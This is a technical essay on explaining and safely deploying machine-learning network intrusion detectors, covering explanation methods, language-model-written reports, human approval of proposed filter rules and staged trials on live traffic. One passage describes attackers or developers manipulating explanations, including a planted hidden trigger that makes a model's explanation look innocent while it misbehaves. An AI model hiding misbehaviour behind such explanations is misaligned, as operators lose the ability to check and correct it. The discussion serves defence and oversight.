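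Besides being accurate and consistent, an explanation has to help someone do their job. The staff exercise with past blocks tests this directly by showing the explanations to only half of the group. An explanation also has to be short enough to use. For one malicious Android app, LRP marked 14 features as clearly relevant, while LEMNA marked 2,048, too many to check during a phone call.

The explanation must also be ready in time. Warnecke and colleagues report that LEMNA needed about an hour for their largest app, which had 530,000 features. Flow records have far fewer features, but there can still be too many flows to explain in time. If each explanation takes half a second (500 queries of a millisecond each), one processor would need about 14 hours to explain 100,000 blocks, and about 58 days to explain 10 million blocks during a flood. It's more practical to explain a block only when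 someone asks. The operator then has to keep the flow's features and the exact version of the model that blocked it. Otherwise, a vendor that has since retrained the model can only explain what the new version would have done.

### Results on network data

Warnecke and colleagues' detectors examined files and code. For network alerts, the most detailed scores come from Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*. They used 60 days of alerts from Suricata, the rule-based detector, at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. They trained a neural network to sort the alerts into important and irrelevant ones, and it misclassified 15 of 4,000 test alerts. They then compared four methods on 2,000 alerts:

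| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Change between similar alerts (lower is better) | Agreement with analysts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.0008 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

To measure faithfulness, Kalakoti and colleagues replaced random groups of features with baseline values and measured how closely the change in the model's output correlated with the total importance the explanation method had given those features. Integrated Gradients came last, although it had the best average in Warnecke and colleagues' removal test. The two studies used different models, data and measures, so an engineer can't pick a method from either ranking and has to test the candidates on the operator's own detector.

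For the last column, the university's security analysts named five features they considered essential for judging an alert. The score is the share of these features in a method's top five. DeepLIFT included 3.4 of the five on average. This score measures whether the explanation matches what analysts believe, not whether it matches the model. If the model relied on a shortcut, a faithful explanation would include the shortcut and score lower.

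A related measure was supposed to give the share of total importance that falls on the analysts' five features. DeepLIFT's mean was 0.78, with a standard deviation of 25, which is impossible for a share between 0 and 1. The formula divides by total importance, which can be close to zero when positive and negative values cancel. An operator should disregard this measure.

Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, tested Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT on neural networks trained on three public intrusion datasets. They conclude that these methods score high on robustness (the explanation survives deliberate interference) and completeness (the method can explain every flow). The completeness result is partly an assumption, because they argue that methods with access to a model's internals are complete by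 design. To test robustness, they adapted an attack that other researchers had built against LIME and SHAP, and these three methods may resist it only because they work differently.

Their removal test also differs from Warnecke and colleagues' because it leaves out the top features in training as well as in testing before measuring the loss of accuracy. This shows whether the task requires those features, but not whether the original model used them, because a retrained model can switch to correlated ones. The test would then wrongly count against an accurate explanation. One of the three datasets is CIC-IDS-2017, where nPrintML learned to recognise the attackers' position in the network. A method that passes every test on this dataset may be accurately describing a model that relies on such a shortcut.

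None of these three studies tested whether explanations help people make decisions. The Estonian analysts supplied a list of features, and the rest of the scores came from calculations. Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, interviewed security experts about explanations for system logs, malware and manipulated images. They report very poor usability and little connection between the explanations and what experts know. They also warn that metrics alone can mislead, because a method can score well while giving high importance to irrelevant features.

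Such interviews are unusual. In *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2023) classified 75 studies. They found that 58% aimed to help the people who use a model, but researchers had carried out user studies in only 14% of cases.

### A faithful explanation of a wrong block

The clinic's explanation could pass all the computational tests, and the block would still be wrong. Returning size or destination to normal would bring the score well below the threshold, repeated runs would agree, and the other clinics would get the same reasons. But a thief who copied 6 gigabytes to a new server at the same hour would get an identical, equally convincing explanation, because this model would receive the same three values.

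Perin, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks*, make the general point that an explanation identifies what influenced a decision but doesn't establish that the decision is dependable enough for automatic action. They recommend adding a calibrated estimate of confidence and sending a flow to a person if the training data contained little like it. They report no experiments on this. These measures might help if the training data contained no large uploads to new servers. If it contained many thefts that involved such uploads but no archive moves, the system would probably misjudge an archive move with high confidence.

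The operator could also show the agent what happened after earlier blocks with the same reasons. If staff had investigated 80 blocks for "large upload, new destination" and reversed 60 of them, the agent would have good grounds to doubt the next one. Blocks that nobody investigated shouldn't count as correct, or the record will make the model look better than it is.

### When someone manipulates the explanation

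Perin and colleagues describe several ways to manipulate explanations. An attacker may craft traffic that changes the explanation but not the verdict. A developer may make a model appear to rely on acceptable features while it uses others. Someone with access to the training process may plant a hidden trigger, so that the explanation looks innocent exactly when the model misbehaves. In 2019, Warnecke and colleagues noted that strong defences did not yet exist, and Perin and colleagues still say that explanation methods aren't robust by construction.

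An operator who relies on a vendor's explanations is therefore trusting the vendor for both the detector and the account of how it works. The operator can get some independent evidence by running the removal test on their own traffic. Staff should also check the raw flow record before they lift or confirm a block, since a manipulated explanation may not match it.

Honest explanations can also help attackers. Nadeem and colleagues criticise designs that expose explanations to adversaries as well as users. A support desk faces this problem whenever it explains a block to a customer who may be a thief. An honest clinic can respond if it is told that the upload was unusually large and went to a new server. The exact threshold and feature scores would mostly help someone trying to stay below the limit.

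### Explanations written by language models

A list such as "size 0.51, destination 0.42" is hard for most people to use, so some researchers have a language model turn it into prose. Islam and Saha (2026), in *From Detection to Response*, built a system that does this for floods. Neural networks classify a flow as benign or as one of two kinds of flood. Software then builds a prompt from the verdict, the neural network's confidence, five features and passages from official security guidance. A language model uses the prompt to write a report with a rationale, a threat assessment and recommended actions.

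The language model has no access to the detector's calculations, so the five features are the main link between its rationale and the reasons for the decision. The design ranks features by how much a small change in each one changes the score. For their experiments, however, Islam and Saha also selected five features for each dataset from their own knowledge of security. The prompt introduces its features as the ones "most influential in this decision". If a feature was selected by hand, nobody has shown that it influenced the decision, and the reader of the report can't tell.

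The system also attaches a prewritten interpretation to each feature. In one example, it interprets a time-to-live value of 245 as a sign of possible packet spoofing, in which the sender fakes its address. Some ordinary devices start this counter at 255 and each router lowers it by one, so a legitimate packet that passes through ten routers also arrives with 245. If the detector wrongly flagged that packet, the report could present a normal value as evidence of an attack and cite official guidance on how to respond.

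The published scores would not reveal such a mistake. Islam and Saha compared 36 reports with three reference texts, one for each class of traffic. Adding the official guidance to the prompt raised BLEU, which measures shared wording, from 0.06 to 0.20, and BERTScore, which compares meaning, from 0.87 to 0.90. But every report on the same kind of flood is compared with the same reference text, whatever the individual flow looked like, so a report could get every feature wrong and still score well. The reference texts also draw on some of the official documents that the system retrieves, so copying from those documents raises the score. No analyst used the reports in this evaluation.

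If a prompt contains only the verdict, the language model has to invent a rationale from general knowledge about attacks, and it can do this as fluently for a wrong block as for a correct one. A more capable language model would write better prose but would still have no information about the decision beyond the verdict.

An operator can test whether a report depends on the evidence by changing the facts in the prompt. For example, an engineer could ask for a report on the clinic's upload, then change the size from 6 gigabytes to 6 megabytes and keep the verdict. If the second report still describes a huge transfer, the text doesn't depend on the evidence. The engineer should also check every feature and number in a report against the flow record, and run the removal test on the features it names. A phrase such as "consistent with a compromised machine" needs particular care, because neither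 the record nor the SHAP scores contain evidence that someone has broken into the clinic's computer.

For routine blocks, a fixed template avoids most of these problems. The template could read, "We stopped this upload because it was [size] and went to [destination], which your computer had not used before." If those two features pass the removal test, software can fill in the template from the flow record. Otherwise, the software should leave the reason blank and pass the case to an engineer.

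## Turning detections into rules that operators can approve

A support agent has to explain the clinic's blocked upload because the model acted before anyone reviewed its decision. An operator can avoid this by having the software propose a filter rule, such as "drop requests from this address to the login page for ten minutes". A person approves, changes or refuses the rule, or software checks it against limits the operator set in advance. An ordinary filter then applies the approved rule, and the model no longer classifies every packet.

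With this arrangement, the operator can test the rule itself by running it on stored traffic and counting the legitimate flows it would have stopped. If the rule comes from an inaccurate explanation of a model, the stated reason may be wrong, but the filter still blocks exactly the traffic that matches. But a rule can multiply a mistake. A model that misjudges one flow might block only that flow, while a rule based on that misjudgment blocks everything that matches until the rule expires or someone removes it.

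### What a proposal should contain

Google Cloud's Adaptive Protection service uses one set of models to detect an unusual surge in traffic to a website and another set to write a rule to block it. The *Adaptive Protection overview* includes a sample alert with a confidence of about 0.72 for a surge of 5,000 requests a second. The proposed rule would block 95% of the surge and 0.1% of normal traffic. These numbers illustrate the alert's format and don't measure how well the service works.

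Suppose the same alert came from a hospital's booking site, which normally receives 2,000 requests a second. A complete proposal might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Match condition | Requests for the home page from a browser that calls itself "QuickFetch" |
| Reason | 95% of the extra requests match, but hardly any normal ones do |
| Confidence | 0.72 that the surge is an attack |
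| Normal traffic it would hit | 0.1%, or 2 requests a second |
| Scope | The booking site only |
| Action | Drop |
| Expiry | 15 minutes |

Staff should be able to check the reason against what they know. *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents a framework with this aim, which explains alerts in a way that fits analysts' knowledge of their field.

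The estimate of how much normal traffic a rule would block can badly understate the harm. The software calculates it from the site's usual traffic, so it leaves out legitimate visitors who have only just arrived. If the surge consists of patients responding to a text message about flu jabs, almost every blocked request will be legitimate, but the estimate will still be 0.1%. Even when the estimate is right, the two blocked requests a second might all come from patients who use the same screen reader.

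Scope matters most for CGNAT addresses, because a rule that blocks the whole address can cut off a thousand customers instead of one. The expiry time limits how long a mistaken block can last.

### Working through one proposal

Suppose the hospital's servers can handle 4,000 requests a second, and that requests fail at random when more arrive. During the surge 7,000 arrive, so 3,000 fail. The rule would drop 4,750 requests from the surge and 2 normal ones, which leaves the servers with plenty of room. The number of patients' requests that fail each second depends on what the surge is:

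| | Operator approves the rule | Operator refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| The surge is an attack | 2 | 857 |
| The surge is patients | 4,752 | 3,000 |

Approving the rule saves 855 requests a second if the surge is an attack and costs 1,752 if it isn't. If p is the chance of an attack, approval does less harm when:

p × 855 > (1 − p) × 1,752, which gives p > 67%

The alert's confidence of 0.72 is only just high enough, and the operator doesn't know whether the score is calibrated. The calculation is also slightly biased towards approval, because a patient whose request fails at random can reload the page, while the rule blocks the same patients every time.

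The operator therefore needs more evidence. The web team confirms that it hasn't sent patients a message or released a new app. In a sample of 50 matching visits, none loaded the home page's images or opened the booking form, as a patient's browser normally would. The probability of an attack now looks far higher than 67%, so the operator approves the rule for 15 minutes. In that time the rule will wrongly block about 1,800 requests, but without it about 770,000 would fail. If the web team had just texted 30,000 patients a link to an app called QuickFetch, the operator should have refused.

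Google Cloud strongly recommends trying a new rule in preview mode first, where the firewall logs matches without acting on them. At the hospital, about 51,000 requests from patients would fail during a one-minute preview, so previews suit proposals that arrive while the servers still have spare capacity. The operator can also adjust a proposal instead of refusing it. Google Cloud's *Adaptive Protection use cases* suggests using the figures for each part of the match condition to narrow or widen the rule.

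### A detector made of rules

Adaptive Protection uses models to detect an attack and then writes a rule. *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei et al., 2026) describes a detector that consists entirely of rules, so the explanation cannot differ from what the detector does. The rules describe legitimate traffic to each server, and the detector flags any traffic that matches none of them. It can be trained without examples of attacks.

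A neural network learns the rules from eight features of each legitimate flow, including measures of timing and size. For every flow, it produces a lower and an upper limit for each feature. For example, an encrypted web flow with 14 packets towards the server and an average packet length of 512 bytes might produce a rule that accepts 9 to 22 packets and average lengths of 430 to 610 bytes. The network also learns which features to leave out of a rule.

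The limits must be wide enough to accept legitimate flows that the training data lacks, but narrow enough to exclude attacks. One part of the training objective therefore penalises narrow ranges, and another penalises ranges that cover a lot of space but few legitimate flows. The network must also reconstruct the original flow from random points within its limits, which keeps the limits close to the traffic they describe.

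This produces one rule per training flow, many of them overlapping. A compiler merges the rules for each server into a smaller set that accepts the same traffic, and translates them into the format of Suricata, the rule-based detector. A final rule raises an alert for all other traffic. For each alert, the system finds the nearest rule and lists the conditions the flow broke, for example that its average packet length was 1,400 bytes when the rule allows at most 610.

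Fu and colleagues report F1 scores of at least 98.79% on six public datasets. They say that IDSForge reduces F1 error, which they define as the distance from a perfect score, by a factor of 5.7 to 47 compared with the best existing detector trained only on legitimate traffic. The factor of 47 comes from a dataset where the other detector scored 94.82% and IDSForge scored 99.89%.

These scores come from tests in which half of the flows were attacks. On the three datasets for which Fu and colleagues also give error rates, the false positive rate was between 0.10% and 0.50%. If an operator blocked every flow that triggered an alert on the example network with 100 million legitimate flows a day, they would wrongly block 100,000 to 500,000 flows a day, and only 17% to 50% of blocks would be correct.

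The rules run fast enough for a busy link. On a 16-core server, Suricata handled 7.8 gigabits a second, with a median delay of 3.1 microseconds per packet. However, the F1 scores fell by 0.69 to 2.11 percentage points, because Suricata computes the features gradually as packets arrive. This drop is large because the rules had scored within 1.03 points of perfect on the same datasets.

Each rule is plain text with its own identifier. Operators can tighten, relax or disable a rule, or add new ones, and the changes take effect when Suricata reloads, without retraining. The rules describe permitted traffic, so removing one makes the system flag more, the opposite of removing a blocklist entry. To stop a wrong block, operators have to widen a rule or add one.

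When the false positive rate on traffic that staff have checked exceeds 1%, the system retrains the network on the confirmed mistakes and on artificial flows generated from the existing rules. It then adds new rules for the affected server. The updated rules still accept everything the old ones did, so the system keeps accepting known legitimate behaviour. But if an analyst marks a data theft as legitimate, the system may go on accepting similar thefts until someone finds the rule responsible. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on trusted staff and plan to protect it against manipulated feedback.

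### Rules from a detector the operator already has

An operator who already runs a neural network may not want to replace it. *xNIDS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains the network's detections and turns the explanations into rules. Many such detectors score a packet partly on the packets before it, which LIME and SHAP normally ignore. xNIDS first looks for a small set of recent packets that gives almost the original score. It then fits a weighted sum to altered copies of these packets, as LIME does, but treats related header fields as groups.

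The software chooses each rule's scope by counting which element is most common among the suspicious packets. If it is a source address, the rule covers one flow or one machine. If it is a protocol or port, several machines are probably involved, and the rule covers flows from all of them. Each rule has a target, an action, a priority and an expiry time. Operators can exempt critical services and choose how aggressively to block.

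Wei and colleagues tested the rules on two sets of recorded attacks. They then examined the mistakes, repaired what they could and measured the wrong blocks again:

| Strategy | What the rules block | Malicious traffic blocked before repairs | Legitimate traffic blocked before repairs | Legitimate traffic blocked after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Flagged flows only | 74.28% | 0.32% | Under 0.04% |
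| Assertive | Flows or whole machines, depending on the scope | 95.72% | 1.46% | Under 0.04% |
| Aggressive | Whole machines | 97.34% | "Many", with no average given | Up to 0.2% |

Infected machines were sending a flood of connection requests alongside legitimate traffic that used a different protocol. One repair narrowed the rules to cover only the connection requests, which reduced the number of wrongly blocked samples of this kind from 136,425 to zero. Other repairs involved retraining the detector. An operator on a new network won't have found and fixed that network's errors yet, so the figures from before the repairs are the better guide. Even the passive strategy's 0.32% would mean 320,000 wrong blocks a day on the example network.

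xNIDS can explain a detection and write a rule in less than a second, but some filters can't apply the whole rule. The expiry time works with OpenFlow, a standard for controlling switches, but Wei and colleagues could not set one in iptables, a common Linux firewall. An operator who approves a ten-minute block there needs another program to delete it after ten minutes. The choice of expiry can also be poor. In one example, the rule blocks a machine that has been scanning the network for as long as the filter allows, although its owner might clean it within the hour.

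### Rules from traffic that networks want discarded

At an internet exchange point, many networks connect to pass traffic to one another. A network under attack can ask the others to discard all traffic to the victim's address, a practice called blackholing. Some networks ignore the request, so the unwanted traffic still reaches the exchange. *IXP Scrubber* (Wichtlhuber, Strehle and colleagues, 2022) used these requests as training labels, so experts did not have to label the traffic by hand.

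Researchers collected blackholed traffic at five internet exchanges in Europe and the United States, along with a similar number of ordinary flows. Software then searched for combinations of header values that often appeared in the blackholed traffic. One rule matches packets of 400 to 500 bytes sent from port 123, which time servers use, to port 28960. Large replies from port 123 are typical of a flood in which the attacker tricks time servers into sending their replies to the victim.

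The labels are imperfect because blackholing also discards legitimate traffic to the victim. Wichtlhuber and colleagues estimate that up to 12.5% of the blackholed traffic may be harmless.

The search produced 7,859 rules, and the software discarded those that didn't predict blackholing. When one rule was a broader version of another, it also removed the broader one if doing so barely reduced confidence or coverage. That left 367 rules, and staff can accept each one, decline it or set it aside for later.

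The time-server rule has a confidence of 0.99, meaning that 99% of the matching flows in the dataset were blackholed. But about half of the traffic in that dataset was blackholed. On the example network, where one flow in a thousand is malicious, only about 9% of matches would be malicious if the rule matched malicious and benign flows at the same rates as in the dataset. IXP Scrubber reduces this problem by using a second model to decide which addresses are under attack and applying the rules to those addresses, where much more of the traffic is malicious.

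The second model analyses all the traffic to an address over one minute. It recognised 98.8% of the records from blackholed addresses and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the others. Wichtlhuber and colleagues ran the system at the five exchanges without dropping any traffic, so they couldn't observe how blocking would have affected users.

### What rules lose and what they gain

Simple rules can miss attacks that a more complicated model catches. Wichtlhuber and colleagues compared the two on attacks that an exchange had launched against its own machines. The model scored 0.961 and the rules alone scored 0.917 on a variant of the F1 score that gives more weight to precision. The rules recognised 84.7% of the records from attacked addresses and wrongly flagged about 6.2% of the rest (the paper appears to swap the two error rates).

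IDSForge shows no such loss on public datasets. On CIC-IDS2017 it scored 99.65%, and the black-box model ET-BERT scored 99.63%. This comparison provides little evidence about performance on live traffic, because CIC-IDS2017 contains several shortcuts and ET-BERT has relied on them before. IDSForge could also benefit from some of these shortcuts, for example if every attack of one kind came from a tool with unusual timing.

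Rules also go out of date, and keeping them current makes them harder to review. Fu and colleagues trained IDSForge on legitimate traffic from a Tuesday and tested it on later days. When they updated the rules but not the neural network, precision was 19.48 percentage points lower than with the full method. The full method therefore handles new applications better, but after each update the filter contains rules that nobody has read. An operator could require approval for every new rule, but this would cause more false alarms while the rules wait.

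Attackers can also adapt. Someone who learns that a filter drops packets of 400 to 500 bytes can try to send larger ones. IDSForge lists the conditions a flow breaks, which shows how far the flow would have to change to pass. This would help an attacker as much as it helps an analyst. Fu and colleagues leave the problem of attackers who probe or imitate the rules to future work.

In return, staff can predict what a rule will do. An engineer who reads the time-server rule can tell that it won't affect ordinary web browsing, and can check whether any legitimate service uses those two ports. Nobody could work this out from the weights of a neural network. A rule also keeps the same meaning when a vendor retrains the model that proposed it.

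This advantage shrinks when there are many rules or they are hard to interpret. IDSForge needed 15,850 rules for CIC-IDS2017, which records a network of only 25 users. A rule that accepts between 9 and 22 packets is easy to read, but even an expert may not know why 23 would be suspicious.

### Do people really review the proposals?

In a small test by Wichtlhuber and colleagues, two network operators and three of the researchers, none of whom had designed the method for finding rules, each reviewed 38 proposed rules. They took 6.62 minutes on average, or about 10 seconds per rule. The rules they accepted would have dropped 76.73% of the attack traffic and 0.43% of the legitimate traffic.

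This is encouraging for rules about familiar floods, which an expert can often recognise from a port number. But the reviewers were not working during an attack, and 0.43% would still mean 430,000 wrong blocks a day on the example network. At 10 seconds each, IDSForge's 15,850 rules would take about 44 hours to review, and most would need more thought than a rule with a well-known port number.

Proposals are harder to review during an attack. Suppose a wave of floods produces 200 proposals in ten minutes, and 10 of them would cut off a legitimate service. One person would have to decide every three seconds. If that person approved everything without reading it, 95% of the decisions would be right, so a good record of approvals doesn't show that anyone is reviewing the proposals. Similarly, the incident handlers studied by Nyre-Yu and colleagues nearly always agreed with their model, but that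 doesn't show that they checked its output.

The operator can test whether staff catch harmful rules by mixing some known bad proposals in with the real ones. In a practice session, staff might see 100 real proposals from past attacks and 20 that would block a hospital, a payment service or a popular video-calling program. If they approve most of the 20, their review delays the response and offers little protection.

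Staff will make better decisions if they have fewer to make. Software can combine proposals that differ only in the source address and sort them by how much normal traffic each would affect, largest first. The operator must also decide what happens when nobody responds. If a proposal takes effect after a minute without a response, the system is approving it automatically, even if the screen has an "Approve" button.

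### When automatic approval is defensible

Automatic approval makes sense when waiting for a person would do more harm than a mistaken rule. This is often the case with floods, most of which end within ten minutes, according to Cloudflare. If the server still has spare capacity, waiting is usually safer because the extra traffic does little damage while someone investigates.

Adaptive Protection can deploy its suggested rules without an operator's approval. Google Cloud's *Automatically deploy Adaptive Protection suggested rules* lists four default settings. The load on the service must be above 80% of the set capacity, the confidence must exceed 0.5, and the estimated effect on normal traffic must be below 1%. Under the fourth setting, the firewall stops acting against each identified attacker after two hours. The rule still applies to new requests, so operators who want to end it entirely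 must do so separately.

The load requirement is sensible because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The other limits are too loose for the hospital. The hospital's proposal would meet all three conditions, so the system would approve it even if the surge came from patients. The minimum confidence of 0.5 is well below the 67% needed for blocking to do less harm than waiting. A rule that affected just under 1% of normal traffic could also stop about 144,000 legitimate requests in two hours.

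The hospital could require higher confidence and let the system take only a milder action without human approval. Google Cloud lets customers choose a challenge or a rate limit instead of a block. A challenge would let most real patients through, and the operator could then decide whether to drop the rest. The hospital should also add a higher-priority rule that always allows essential traffic, such as requests from its own wards.

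Suspected data theft is a harder case, because a single upload doesn't overload anything and the data may be gone before a person looks. Holding that connection for a few minutes and alerting the on-call operator may be reasonable. Automatically blocking the customer's whole address, or every upload to the same archive, would be much harder to justify.

Staff can also approve rules before an attack. With IXP Scrubber, they could review the 367 rules in advance, and the filter could apply the accepted ones as soon as the second model detected an attack on a particular address. New kinds of attack would match none of these rules, so Wichtlhuber and colleagues suggest limiting the rate of traffic to the victim in those cases. This gives staff time to examine newly proposed rules without cutting the victim off.

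## Testing on live traffic before the model may block

Operators have to find out how often a model would be wrong on their network, whether it blocks traffic itself or proposes rules that do. The safest way is to increase its power gradually. Engineers first replay recorded traffic through the model, then run it in shadow mode, let it block traffic for a small share of customers, and finally extend blocking to everyone.

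### Why benchmark scores don't count

A high score on records held back from the training dataset is a reason to start such a trial, but not a substitute for any part of it. In *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest*, Tang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on a public dataset and kept identical records out of the test set. The version they built for live traffic had an F1 score of 0.970, but it caught 1 of 105 attacks on a recording from their own laboratory. It raised no alerts in five further one-minute attack sessions.

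A detector that almost never raises an alert will pass any test for wrong blocks, so the operator needs a minimum detection rate as well as a limit on wrong blocks. The random forest flagged none of the 433 normal events in the laboratory recording, but it flagged 439 of 2,375 flows (18%) in ordinary traffic from two laptops, four phones and a tablet. Tang and colleagues don't call this a false positive rate, because nobody had labelled the flows.

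Scores can vary greatly even within one dataset. *XAI-SDN* (2026) describes a flood detector that flagged 5 of 9,311 legitimate test flows, a false positive rate of 0.0537%, when the researchers split the data once by time. Over ten random splits, the rate averaged 5.77% and varied widely. The paper treats the higher figure as more representative of real use. On the example network with 100 million legitimate flows a day, the lower rate would mean about 54,000 wrong blocks and the higher rate about 5.8 million.

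Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider (2023), in *SoK: Pragmatic Assessment of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, argue that published research gives little basis for estimating the practical value of machine-learning intrusion detectors. They propose a "pragmatic assessment" that includes factors such as hardware, and they retested existing methods in hundreds of configurations on four hardware platforms. *A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection* (2026) notes a lack of research on deploying DDoS detectors at the scale of an internet provider.

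Research on models that manage mobile networks has a similar gap. Of the 72 studies reviewed in *From Data to Deployment*, 45 only analysed previously collected data, and four measured how the network performed after the system had acted. None reached what the review calls sustained live control, which requires repeated automatic action on a working network, with monitoring and a way to undo changes. Operators will usually have to produce their own evidence about live blocking.

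### A plan for the trial

The review recommends moving from replay to tests with real equipment, then to limited use in the field, and then to wider use. For the example network, with a limit of 1,000 wrong blocks a day (a false positive rate of 0.001%), a plan for a blocking model might look like this:

| Stage | What engineers measure | Length | The model advances if | The model goes back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
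| Replay | Wrong blocks, detection of known attacks, speed under load | Until it has processed recordings from every season | It stays within the limit and catches enough attacks | It blocks an essential service or can't keep up |
| Shadow mode | What it would have blocked, by customer and service | Six weeks, including a month-end | It stays within the limit for the whole period, with no changes to the model | Staff find a repeated mistake |
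| Blocking for 1% of customers | Wrong blocks, failed connections and complaints | Four weeks | Even the high end of the estimated error rate is within the limit | It cuts off an essential service or exceeds the limit |
| Blocking for 10%, 50%, then all | The same, at each step | Two weeks a step | The results hold at each step | The results get worse |

These durations are only a starting point, and a network with strong yearly patterns may need longer. The operator should set the rules for the test, such as its size, before seeing any results, so that nobody can explain away a bad week. If engineers retrain the model or change the threshold, they have to restart the current stage, because the earlier results came from a different detector.

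### Replaying recorded traffic

Replaying recorded traffic takes few resources and can't hurt anyone. It also makes labelling easier, because staff often can't tell on the day whether an odd connection was an attack. Six months later, they may know which machines were infected and which customers had just changed backup company. Storing every packet for a year is rarely practical, so an operator might keep flow records for the whole year and full recordings of selected days.

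The replay should include the complete system, as *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) illustrates. It describes two detectors connected to a firewall. The first flagged 6.61% of purely benign traffic. The paper reports that the second reduced flagged benign flows from 2,517 to five, none of which scored high enough to be blocked. But the system uses the higher of the two detectors' scores, so the second detector can't lower a high score from the first. Some other step, such as a higher threshold for blocking, must explain part of the improvement. Engineers can avoid this uncertainty by counting the blocks the last step produces.

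The model could also wrongly block some benign flows even though it blocked none in the test. If 2,517 flows were 6.61% of the benign traffic, the test contained about 38,000 benign flows. By the rule of three (3/n), the true rate of wrong blocks could still be as high as 0.008%, or about 7,900 a day on the example network.

Engineers should also speed up the replay until something fails. Tang and colleagues' benchmark model could classify about 20 flows a second one at a time, and about 15,000 a second in batches of 1,024. These figures leave out the time needed to record the traffic and compute its features. The example network averages nearly 1,200 flows a second, so the model could keep up only by classifying flows in batches. Tang and colleagues recommend measuring the delay from flow to alert and the number of packets lost as the load rises.

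Replaying recorded traffic doesn't show how programs respond when a filter blocks them. A real program may retry, switch to another server or give up.

### Unusual days and other networks

An ordinary week contains few of the events that cause the worst mistakes. Engineers should therefore deliberately collect unusual legitimate traffic from events such as the first backup after a company moves offices, the release of a large game update, and the start of concert ticket sales. They should calculate a separate error rate for each event, since the overall rate can be low even when the model blocks a whole service.

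Some of these events are easy to stage. *SHIELD* (2025), a paper about a detector for ransomware on disks, suggests adding "benign stress" such as backups, file synchronisation and compression. The researchers also tried five harmless programs that were absent from the training data. The detector wrongly flagged up to 3.6% of their activity, but never more than twice in a row. It stops a program from writing to the disk only after four malicious verdicts out of five. Network engineers can run several backup programs on test machines and see whether their own model's false alarms come close enough together to trigger a block.

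Sudden crowds are harder to simulate. Replaying a normal day's traffic at ten times the speed raises the packet rate but shortens every gap between packets, whereas a real crowd often congests the line and lengthens those gaps. A recording of an actual ticket sale, even from another operator, is better evidence.

Traffic changes with the seasons as people and programs use the network differently. A university model trained on term-time traffic may have no data from enrolment week, and a shop's model may have none from the December sales. Engineers should train on earlier months and test on later ones, because the operator will also run the model on traffic newer than its training data. Only four of the 72 studies in *From Data to Deployment* explicitly separated their training and test data by time or place.

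Pekár and colleagues warn that a model often performs worse when it moves from one organisation's network to another's. An operator can test for this by exchanging traffic recordings with another operator, if privacy rules allow, or by mixing in outside traffic. *IDSMorph* (2026) reports adding traffic from WIDE, a Japanese research network, to traffic from a live deployment. The paper's detector kept an F1 score above 99%, while several competing methods fell below 5% because of false positives. Poor results on outside traffic don't always rule out a model that will run only on the operator's own network, but by next year that network's traffic may also differ from what the model was trained on.

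### Altered attacks

Attackers change their methods when something stops them, so engineers also test altered versions of known attacks. A model that passes may still fail on new kinds of attack, so an operator should ask for test results on both. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) ran both tests on four detectors trained on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. When Zaro altered the measurements of known attacks, the detectors still caught 90.9% to 99.7% of them under the strongest changes tested. When Zaro instead tested the detectors on one family of attacks left out of their training data, average detection ranged from 22.8% for a neural network to 76.2% for a random forest.

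The altered traffic also has to be possible. Many tests change the numbers in a flow record directly, for example by raising the byte count without changing the packet sizes. Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *Generating traffic-level adversarial examples from feature-level specifications*, point out that the usual methods ignore the constraints on real traffic. It's safer to run attack tools with different settings against test machines and record what they send. Engineers then know that the traffic can exist and that the attack still works after the change.

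Attackers can also forge the sender's address on some kinds of packet. If the system blocks any address that appears to send suspicious packets, an attacker could cut off an innocent customer by forging that customer's address. Engineers should send forged packets on a test network and confirm that these alone never cause the system to block an address.

Passing these tests shows only that the model resists the changes the engineers thought of. A real attacker can keep trying, and once the model blocks traffic, the attacker can learn from failed connections which attempts the model detects.

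### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the model receives the operator's current traffic, including traffic from the newest programs. Pekár and colleagues say this is usually the first step in deploying a model. Every flow that the model would have blocked still goes through, so staff can see what happened next. The existing filters stay in place, so the trial can't show how the model would treat traffic that they already remove.

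Tang and colleagues suggest monitoring ordinary traffic for 24 to 48 hours or longer. Two days is enough to find a fault that affects everyone, but could miss one that affects only a payroll run on the last day of the month. Six weeks will include at least one month-end and probably a few large software updates.

Shadow mode can reveal errors quickly, as a case from another field shows. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes software that checks the output of AI agents for faults. On its first run with live data, a check for repeated boilerplate text wrongly flagged star ratings, which repeat for good reason, in about ten sources. If the software had already been enforcing its verdicts, it would have repeated the mistake every day. The developers corrected the check the same day and then began a 26-day trial under rules they had fixed in advance. The software raised no alarms during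 the trial, which is good evidence that they had removed the false alarm but doesn't show that the software would catch a real fault. They tested that separately.

*IDSMorph* reports a month-long deployment on live traffic, covering 2.268 billion records, with a precision of 0.9999 and a detection rate of 100%. Less than 0.0005% of the traffic was malicious or anomalous. If that share refers to records, there were at most about 11,300 such records, and the reported precision implies roughly one false positive in the month. Before accepting such a result, an operator should ask who labelled the flagged records and how anyone checked the other two billion for missed attacks.

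Fewer than one flow in 200,000 was malicious in that deployment, compared with the one in a thousand assumed for the example network. At that rate, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.001% would have raised about 22,700 false alarms over the month, and at least two in three of its alarms would have been false.

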